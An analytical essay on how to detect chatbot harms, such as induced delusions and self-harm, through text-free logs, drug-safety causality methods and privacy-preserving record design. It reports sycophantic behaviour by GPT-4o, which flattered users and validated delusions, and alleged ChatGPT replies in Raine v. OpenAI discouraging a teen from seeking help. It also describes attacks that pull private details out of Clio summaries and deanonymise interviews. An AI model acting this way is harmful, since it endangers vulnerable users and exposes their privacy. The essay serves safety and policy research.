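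Nobody can yet calculate an AUC for chatbots, because there is no agreed list of harms that particular models do and don't cause. Based on the drug results, an increase in depression would probably be hard to detect in reports, as it was for heart attacks, because depression is common among people who have never used a chatbot. A small increase caused by a model could go unnoticed for years. A belief that a chatbot is conscious and has chosen the user for a mission is much rarer, and its content suggests that the chatbot is the likely cause. A regulator might need only a handful of reports to detect this harm, as long as its reporting form had a category for it.

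## Whether records without text can reveal new harms and their causes

Somebody has to notice that chatbots feed users' delusions before a reporting form can have a category for them. Classifiers have the same limit. A harm without a category isn't counted, however common it is. Even when a harm has a category, somebody still has to work out whether the model caused it.

### How a harm without a category comes to notice

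The simplest remedy is a category called "other", like the FDA's code for device faults that fit none of its terms. A regulator can tell from a rise in "other" reports that the list is missing something, but not what it is missing. The rise may also be too small to notice. Suppose a regulator normally gets 400 "other" reports about chatbots a month, including five about delusions, and the over-agreeable update from the first section adds 10 more. Chance alone moves a count of 400 by about 20, so nobody would spot the extra 10 in the total. But somebody who read the descriptions would find 15 reports of people who believed they had discovered a new physics with a chatbot's help, and would probably notice the pattern well before reading all 15.

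A sentence or two from the person reporting is enough for this, so a record can include free text without including the chat.

Programs like Clio group similar conversations without needing a list of harms, but the groups depend on what the designers told the program to summarise. If each summary covers only what the user asked for, the conversations of a man who thinks he has overturned relativity will be grouped with those of students doing homework on relativity. His would stand out if the summaries also covered how the chatbot responded to people's ideas, but the designers would have to think of including that beforehand.

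People outside the company can describe any harm they see because they aren't limited to a preset list. They noticed chatbot delusions before the company did.

### Who noticed chatbot delusions

In August 2023, before the cases emerged, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* describes this as speculation at the time. According to PsyPost, he illustrated the risk with imagined patients, including one who had devised a planet-saving climate plan with ChatGPT, and urged clinicians to learn about the technology so they could recognise such symptoms.

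*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company got an early warning in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it.

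These emails were closer to fan mail than to complaints, so their writers probably wouldn't have answered a form that asked "What harm did you suffer?"

OpenAI presumably had many of the conversations already, since ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them. But its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It needed the emails to know what to look for, which weakens the argument that companies should keep text because they can't predict what they will need to search for.

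| When | Who | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard | A hypothesis, with no verified cases |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders | Emails from users |
| From May 2025 | Journalists | Individual people's stories |
| August 2025 | Østergaard again | Emails from users and their relatives, and emerging cases |
| After GPT-5's release in August 2025 | OpenAI's safety staff | A sample of conversations |
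| Late 2025 | Psychiatrists in San Francisco | One patient's chats and medical history |
| February 2026 | Østergaard's research group | Thousands of patients' health records |

The Daily Omnivore's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2026) mentions the emails that Østergaard received. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) reports that the health records contained cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Those cases could appear in the records only if someone mentioned the chatbot to a doctor and the doctor wrote it down.

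In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied a related question by analysing a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and running a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But the research focused on emotional attachment and well-being, and wasn't designed to identify people who believed they had broken the internet with a formula.

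OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania came at least five months after the emails. By then GPT-5, which was less validating, had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how common these signs were in the spring, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering.

A text-free log could have supplied that missing baseline if someone had added a category for delusions in 2023, based on Østergaard's guess. Researchers publish many guesses about AI, and each new category brings false alarms, so a company couldn't act on all of them. But running a classifier and storing its scores without acting on them is a small burden compared with finding out two years later that nobody had counted the cases.

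### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The invented update in the first section is a milder version of this one.

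OpenAI's formal measurements looked good. The model did well in offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, the small group seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to come back every day.

Some staff who tried the model by hand warned that it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The metrics were favorable and the staff's impressions were the only evidence against them, so OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

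Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before release but had not measured it.

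OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thinks this probably amplified the flattery. It then used the same kind of rating in the A/B test, where the model did well because people tend to like being told that they are right. Anybody who relied on ratings and return visits would have counted the flattery as an improvement.

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

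The testers and the public both discovered the fault by reading what the model wrote, but the testers had written their own prompts and users had chosen to share their conversations. A company doesn't need an archive of private conversations to discover a fault that anyone can reproduce in a few minutes.

Faults that appear after weeks of conversation are harder to find this way. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests could reveal such faults without using real people's chats, if the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

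### How drug safety judges a single case

When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, an assessor asks whether the illness began after the first dose and whether anything else could explain it. The assessor also asks whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug (a dechallenge) and whether the illness returned when they took it again (a rechallenge). None of these answers proves much alone, and people often recover from illnesses on their own. But an illness that goes away when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it is hard to explain as coincidence.

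The Naranjo scale, which Lopez and colleagues used in their study of AI assessment, scores the answers to 10 such questions. A total of 0 or less means the drug's role is doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite.

Other causes are especially hard to judge. The AI-assisted scores matched the experts' on that question in 85.4% of cases, but most of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.27.

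*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how this might work for a chatbot. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, started using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she came to believe he had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy, and within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital.

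She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist later stopped that medication and restarted the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She went back to using ChatGPT, where her model had been changed to GPT-5. Three months later, when she was again short of sleep, she became convinced again that she was in contact with her brother, and she returned to hospital.

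This looks like a dechallenge and a rechallenge, but several things changed at once. The hospital had taken her off the stimulant and treated her psychosis, so her recovery may have had nothing to do with leaving the chatbot. Her relapse followed more conversations with ChatGPT, but also a lack of sleep, a return to the stimulant and the end of her antipsychotic treatment.

Nobody designed the Naranjo scale for chatbots, but applying four of its questions to Ms A shows how much depends on the assessor.

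| Question | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm follow the exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | −1 |
| Did it fade after the exposure stopped? | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

Both totals fall in the "possible" range, and one more point from the remaining six questions would lift the generous score to "probable".

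Pierre and colleagues needed the text of the chats, not just their timing, to conclude that ChatGPT had helped Ms A's first delusions to form. Her second delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". A classifier that scored only her messages might have given similar results for both episodes. Scoring the chatbot's replies separately, as the Microsoft detectors described in the first section do, might have revealed the difference without anyone keeping the text.

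Neither kind of record would necessarily have included the stimulant, the antipsychotic or the family history. Those came from her doctors.

### Rolling back an update

Withdrawing an update from millions of people works like a dechallenge, in which a patient stops taking a drug to see whether a side effect goes away. If the rate of delusions rose after the update's release and falls after its withdrawal, the company has strong reason to suspect the update. It can detect this pattern using only counts for each model version. Stein and colleagues argue for linking incident data to usage data partly so that governments can draw this kind of causal connection.

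The April 2025 rollback would have been a poor test, however. The update was live for about five days, which is little time for a delusion to develop and for anyone to report it. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing the two versions could have shown little difference in harm and made the April update look harmless.

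Someone who thinks they have made a great discovery may also go on believing it for months after the model that encouraged the belief is gone, whereas a rash usually fades after the patient stops taking the drug. The company would therefore do better to count new cases than to wait for people already affected to recover.

A rollback also doesn't identify which part of an update was at fault. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined. With enough computing power, staff can separate the changes' effects without using private conversations. They can train versions of the model with and without each change and give every version the same test prompts.

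### Rerunning a conversation

Giving a suspect model back to people to see if they become deluded again would be indefensible, but staff can test the model themselves if a user shares the prompt that got a worrying answer. They can run the prompt on the same version and on the one before. If the older version gives a skeptical answer and the newer one gives an approving answer, the update probably caused the change.

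Rerunning a prompt once can mislead because chatbots' answers are partly random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 reruns would all look fine (0.98⁵⁰). Staff would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. With hundreds of millions of users, even a 2% fault would affect many people.

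ChatGPT can save details about a user and use them in later conversations, so the same question asked from a new account may get a different answer. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Rerunning a conversation faithfully would require the memories saved at the time, which may be as private as the conversation itself.

It would also need the standing instructions that the company gives the model. OpenAI changed these on the Sunday night before the rollback, so the same underlying model could have given users different answers on Saturday and Monday morning.

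A long conversation is harder still to repeat, since each reply depends on everything before it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, discussed below, cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o got a perfect score on one category of self-harm test with single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Someone who reran only the last message might therefore find nothing wrong. With the whole transcript, staff could restore the conversation up to any point and generate the next reply many times.

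Outside researchers may also lose access to the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) described people trying to recreate the model before it disappeared from ChatGPT. An imitation couldn't show what GPT-4o would have said. OpenAI could still do the test if it kept a working copy.

Even a perfect rerun shows only what the model tends to write, not what the person would have believed or done without it.

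### The alleged moderation scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message he sent and every image he uploaded. The figures below are also allegations.

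| Measure | Alleged figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm, September 2024 to April 2025 | 377 |
| Of these, messages that scored above 50% | 181 |
| Of these, messages that scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages a week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages a week by April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day |

The complaint says that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Both could be true if software produced scores that nobody looked at. A text-free log could have contained those scores only if they were produced at the time, rather than in a later analysis of the chats.

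If the scores existed at the time, a log that linked them by account would have shown the situation worsening rapidly, without any text. Flagged messages rose roughly eightfold in four months. A simple rule, such as alerting a reviewer when one account has 10 flagged messages in a week, would have triggered an alert before he died.

A system that counted flagged messages for each account would have found a steep rise in Adam's case, while one that tracked the share of messages flagged might have found no change. According to the complaint, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. If "a few dozen" means about 36 messages, and December was similar, about 1% of his messages were flagged at the start. At 300 messages a day, 20 flagged messages a week is also about 1%.

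Keeping only scores above 90% would also have hidden most of the evidence of a trend. It would have left 23 alerts over about seven months, or fewer than one a week, and removed the other 354 scores, which were individually less certain.

The log would have been wrong on the last night, when Adam uploaded a photograph that made his intention clear to anyone who had read the earlier conversations. According to the complaint, the software scored the photograph 0% for self-harm, apparently because it judged the image without its context.

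The scores also could not have shown what ChatGPT was encouraging him to do. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but a reply urging him to call a crisis line could count as a mention too. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* cites a *Washington Post* analysis of his account that found 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method. Only the text shows what ChatGPT said between the warnings. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, it urged him not to leave in view something that might have led his family to intervene.

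A company could build a classifier for replies that discourage people from seeking help, and count such replies without keeping the text. But the classifier's designers would first have to know that chatbots do this, and they might learn it only from a transcript like Adam's. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. The complaint says that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden.

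OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the full chat history shows the chatbot directing Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and points out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

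In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The two sides have the same conversations but disagree about what caused Adam's death. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, which a log of scores can't, but not whether Adam would have lived without it. His earlier suicidal thoughts are an alternative explanation of the kind a drug assessor would have to weigh, although bad advice can also harm someone already at risk.

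The courts have not answered the question either. A judge grouped the case with 12 others in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, the court was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

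## How private a record is once the conversation is gone

A log of moderation scores like the one alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* contains none of the user's words, but anyone who matched it to a name would learn that a particular teenager was becoming suicidal. Such a log is still much safer to keep than the conversations, because stored conversations have ended up in places users never expected.

### What has happened to stored conversations

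The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted ChatGPT's logs to look for copied articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users could choose to delete their chats and that privacy laws around the world protected that choice.

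By May OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would keep these chats, so Wang ordered it to keep them. Wang's *Order* (2025) covered all output logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted from then on, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order lasted about four and a half months. A deal with the news organisations let OpenAI resume deleting chats on 26 September, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. So if somebody in Ohio deleted a chat about their marriage in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept a copy long afterwards.

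The newspapers' lawyers received a different set of chats, which the law firm Anderson Kill describes as 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, without deleted or temporary chats and with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the newspapers instead of handing over the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer and that a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied her: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the lawyers could use the chats.

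Removing the details was difficult. According to the News Plaintiffs' motion for sanctions (2026), OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that the redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters, which the lawyers needed to search for. In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

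In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the two sides would discuss privacy protections for these conversations at a confidential settlement conference.

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of articles in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The newspapers argue that OpenAI skewed the sample by deleting and replacing conversations, so the true rate may be higher. But nearly all the chats probably came from people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

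Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, went bankrupt in 2026 and put its platform up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

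Forty-two attorneys general objected. The proposed buyer wouldn't have had to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could have resold the data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier draft of the sale contract had left out all nine conditions states had asked for.

On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The new owner will run the service, and users' information moves with it so that they can keep their accounts and chats. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under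 18, but presumably not those of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The court still has to approve the terms at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

The data up for auction also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company that had kept only those scores would have had far less to sell, but a list of people it considered at risk would still have been valuable to a buyer who meant to misuse it.

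### What a record without text gives away

Suppose a log holds only an account code, a time and a category. One code has 14 entries for self-harm, nearly all between one and four in the morning. An employer, an insurer or an abusive partner who knew whose code it was could use this against the person without reading any of the conversations.

Companies often replace a name or phone number with a hash, a code calculated from it, and call the result anonymous. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but the same phone number always produces the same hash, so somebody can hash every possible number and look for a match. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can calculate more than a billion simple hashes a second, so trying them all takes about 10 seconds.

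Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing in this way. The company that holds the key can still work out which account each code belongs to, and so can anyone who steals the key or gets a court order for it. The code is therefore a pseudonym that hides a person's name from most people but still links all of that person's entries.

Completely random codes don't solve the problem either, because the pattern of entries can identify somebody. Netflix once published more than 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers, with random numbers in place of their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong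 and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. The researchers also compared the data with public film reviews by a few dozen people and found what appeared to be the Netflix records of two of them.

A log of AI harms would be harder to search in this way, since Netflix offered thousands of films and the log might have only 20 categories. Recording exact times would remove much of that difficulty. If the log contained a million entries over 90 days, somebody who saw their partner trigger an alert at 2.14 one morning would have only about eight entries to choose from. With the date alone, they would have about 11,000. Recording only the date is therefore a simple and useful protection, but it is weaker against somebody who knows the dates of many of a person's alerts, as a partner might.

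### Details that survive in summaries and redacted reports

A sentence about a conversation can identify the user even if it contains no name. In Anthropic's tests, 1.5% of Clio's first summaries still held private information, which would be 15,000 in every million.

*CLIOPATRA* tested what an attacker could learn from the final group descriptions. The attacker submits conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the model repeat private details in its description of the group. On invented medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. Minimum group sizes give less protection against this attack because the attacker can fill the group with their own conversations. A company that showed the descriptions only to its own staff would be much less exposed than one that published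 them.

Redacted accounts have a similar weakness. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. An AI system with web search linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific papers, which in some cases identified the scientist. Li couldn't link the other 18, and scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish their work. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls the idea that de-identification protects chat logs "nonsense". Li's results suggest that de-identification protects many people, but that nobody can guarantee it will protect a particular person.

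The same applies to reports of harm. The sister in an earlier example wrote that her brother, who was 34, had stopped taking lithium and gone into hospital on 3 May. A nurse on the ward might recognise him from those details. The report could instead be written as "A man in his thirties stopped taking his psychiatric medication after a chatbot congratulated him, and went into hospital in May." This would give a regulator almost as much information and be harder to trace.

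### How long an account's code should last

A company can make a log harder to trace by regularly changing each account's code. For example, it could calculate the code from the account number and a secret key that it replaces every Monday. Once it destroyed the old key, nobody could recalculate last week's codes, so the log would no longer contain one long history of each person.

It would also no longer show harm that builds up over months. A rule that flags any account with 10 worrying messages in a week would still work. But Adam Raine's flagged messages, which allegedly rose eightfold between December and April, would appear to come from a different, unrelated account each week.

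The invented chatbot has 10 million users, 300 of whom are developing a delusion. Suppose the classifier flags each of those 300 in half of the weeks and wrongly flags 1% of the other users each week.

| Life of the code | Rule for a closer look | Affected users found, out of 300 | Other users caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Flagged that week | 150 | About 100,000 |
| 4 weeks | Flagged in at least 3 of the 4 | 94 | About 40 |
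| 12 weeks | Flagged in at least 4 of the 12 | 278 | About 46 |

With weekly codes, nobody could pick out the 150 affected users from 100,000 false alarms. The 12-week code works well because a random mistake rarely affects the same person four times. But real mistakes are less random. A novelist writing about a cult might trigger an alert every week, so the true number of other users would be higher than 46.

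The company could still count flags under any of these codes, and might notice a bad update if the total rises. But it needs the longer-lasting code to discover that the same people are affected repeatedly.

One compromise is to copy a running total, such as "flagged in six of the past 12 weeks", to the new code before destroying the old key. The log would then show which accounts had a persistent problem without showing when each incident happened. But if only one account had a total of 11 last week and only one has 12 this week, they are probably the same account. Grouping high totals as "six or more" would make accounts harder to match this way.

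### Who holds the record, and for how long

Deleting a record protects users only if it happens before somebody demands the record. The 2025 preservation order overrode OpenAI's normal deletion schedule, and a court could do the same to a log of scores. Short retention periods are still worthwhile, because what a company has already deleted can't be leaked, sold or produced in court. They have the same drawback as short-lived codes, since a record kept for 30 days can't reveal a change over four months.

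A company can also split the record between two organisations, with one holding the codes and alerts and the other holding the table that links codes to accounts. A thief who broke into the first would get the alerts without the users' names. This works only if the two organisations are separate. If one company owns both halves, a buyer in bankruptcy could get both. A court with authority over both organisations could also order them to cooperate.

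Access logs deter curious staff and, after a leak, help investigators find out what happened. They don't prevent the leak, and they help only if somebody checks them. Secure hardware can prevent staff from running unapproved programs on the data, but it will still release an account number next to the words "self-harm" if that is what the approved program outputs.

### How NASA removes names

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps the name of the person who filed a report only while its analysts may need to contact them. For example, a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway fills in a form with a strip at the top for a name, address and phone number. Analysts read the report and may phone the pilot to ask what happened. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no record of the pilot's identity.

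Before the report goes into the database, staff remove the names of people and organisations. They also make dates and times less precise, so the public database gives only the month and a six-hour block of the day. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

The pilot can use the stamped strip to prove that they reported an accidental violation within 10 days, in which case the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. NASA can't later disclose a name it no longer has, which makes its promise of confidentiality easier to believe than one that depends on future managers or owners.

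A system for recording AI harms could copy much of this by deleting contact details once an investigator has spoken to the person. But a near miss on a runway is over in minutes, while a delusion can last for months. If NASA's method were applied unchanged, nobody could go back to the patient's sister to ask whether he had recovered, or tell that a second report was about the same man. The regulator could give her a random receipt number so that she could add to the report later, though it would still have no way to contact her.

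### What privacy law allows

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot. A chatbot company can therefore keep a score for a user's suicidal intent without the duties HIPAA places on a hospital that keeps a similar note, although other privacy and consumer laws may apply.

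HIPAA lets doctors report harm without the patient's permission in some cases. They can give information to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect it. They can also tell a company about a safety problem with one of its FDA-regulated products, so a doctor can phone a drug's manufacturer about a patient with liver failure. The FDA doesn't normally regulate general-purpose chatbots, so a psychiatrist who wants to tell OpenAI about an identifiable patient would usually need the patient's permission. A state could make reporting easier by authorising its health department to collect reports about chatbots.

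A doctor can also send a report from which nobody could reasonably identify the patient. Under HIPAA, either an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or the doctor removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, internet addresses and every date more precise than a year. The year alone is too vague to connect a hospital admission in April with a model update in March. Federal guidance also treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifier.

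For public health and research, HIPAA has a more useful option called a limited data set. It can include full dates, but not names, contact details or account numbers, and the recipient must agree not to identify anyone. This would suit a regulator that wanted to compare admissions before and after an update.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers AI companies, and its data-minimisation rule requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. The rule doesn't forbid safety records, but a company must be able to justify each field and how long it keeps it. Possible future need is a weak reason to keep every conversation, but a better reason to keep a model version and a score.

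The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and a self-harm score attached to an account probably counts as health data. One exception allows health data to be used for public health if a law permits it and includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR gives the safety of medicines and medical devices as an example but doesn't mention chatbots, so a European law requiring reports of AI harms would be easier to defend in court if it specified which health data companies may collect.

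The GDPR treats a pseudonym as personal data when its holder can trace it to a person. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. A regulator that received only pseudonymised entries might therefore have fewer duties than the company that held the key linking them to users.

Destroying the key has a drawback for users as well as investigators. If someone asks to see or delete their entries, the company may no longer be able to find them. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying information just to answer such requests.

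## Which fields a minimal record needs

Several organisations have published forms for reporting AI incidents, but the fields those forms share don't work well as a minimal record, because each form describes one incident at a time. A rise in delusions from 10 users in a million to 30 isn't visible in any single incident. The forms also differ in their basic fields. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a 2025 paper, proposes a standard schema because databases differ in structure and sometimes lack the detail needed for analysis.

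### Four published templates

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 reporting criteria, chosen from 88 in four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal of product recalls. Ten were included because at least three of the four sources used them, and the other 19 were added to fill gaps. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

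The date, the country, and the name and version of the system are optional. If they are left blank, the description will probably still name the chatbot, but a regulator can't easily count harms by version from descriptions. Requiring supporting material also creates a privacy risk, because the material a family has is likely to be the chat itself.

CSET's list is for companies that have to report. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, break severity into seven factors, including how long the harm lasted and how many people were exposed to it. They suggest a shorter form for the public, with fields for a description, the AI system and the circumstances.

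The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the software version. It also has fields for serial and lot numbers, which suggests that it is based on a form for physical products. Separate date fields record when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised that it had to report it, so a regulator can see where any delay occurred.

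The fourth template is ICH E2B(R3), the international format for drug reports, which the FDA publishes in its own edition. Besides the four elements of a valid report, it requires a worldwide case number that stays the same when companies and regulators pass the report on.

| | OECD | CSET | EU draft form | ICH E2B(R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Optional | System and model cards | Name, model and software version | Drug, strength and dose |
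| Type of harm | Required, with an "other" option | Seven types | Eight classes, including "other" | Standard medical term |
| Severity | Required | Seven factors | No separate field | Seriousness criteria |
| Date | Optional | Start and end | Incident, detection and awareness | As precise as is known |
| Who was affected | Optional, by broad group | Yes | Number of users | Details such as age and sex |
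| Link to earlier reports | No | No | Reference number | Worldwide case number |
| Action taken | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Optional numbers of deaths and injuries | No separate field | In the description | Coded |
| Who reported it | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version of the classifier or codes | No | No | No | Version of the medical dictionary |
| Total use | Optional, as a rough scale | People exposed to the incident | No | No |

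None of the four has a field for total use over a period. That makes sense for a form about one event, because the person filling it in, who may be a bereaved relative, can't know how many people used the chatbot in a given month. The company has to supply that number separately.

The drug format requires each report to include the version of the medical dictionary used for its codes. A classifier's alerts depend even more on its version, but no AI template has a field for the classifier's version.

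The drug format also has codes that show whether a field is blank because the information is unknown, nobody asked for it, or the sender withheld it for privacy. About a third of the reports on AI medical devices had no event date, and codes like these would have shown why. The standard warns that marking a field as withheld can itself breach confidentiality. A reader who sees that psychiatric history was withheld may guess that the patient has one.

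The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering chatbots. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists nine items for reporting a serious incident. The Commission published a matching template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The first report covers seven of the items, including the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. Only the later analysis of causes has to describe the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them.

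A company can therefore report an incident without quoting the conversation, but someone must still have the conversation when the analysis is due. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that such evidence is often scattered and can easily be lost by the time a company learns of an incident. Companies that sign the code must keep their documentation for at least five years, so anything they quote from a chat could be kept for years after the chat itself is deleted.

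### Removing one field at a time

A minimal record needs a field if removing it would leave an important question about harm unanswered. Applying this test to the evidence on drugs, devices and chatbots gives 11 fields. The list is an inference from that evidence, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Field removed | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Model and system version | Did the harm start with the update? |
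| Classifier version and threshold | Did harm rise, or did the detector change? |
| Category of harm, with an "other" option | Which harm is rising, and does it have a name yet? |
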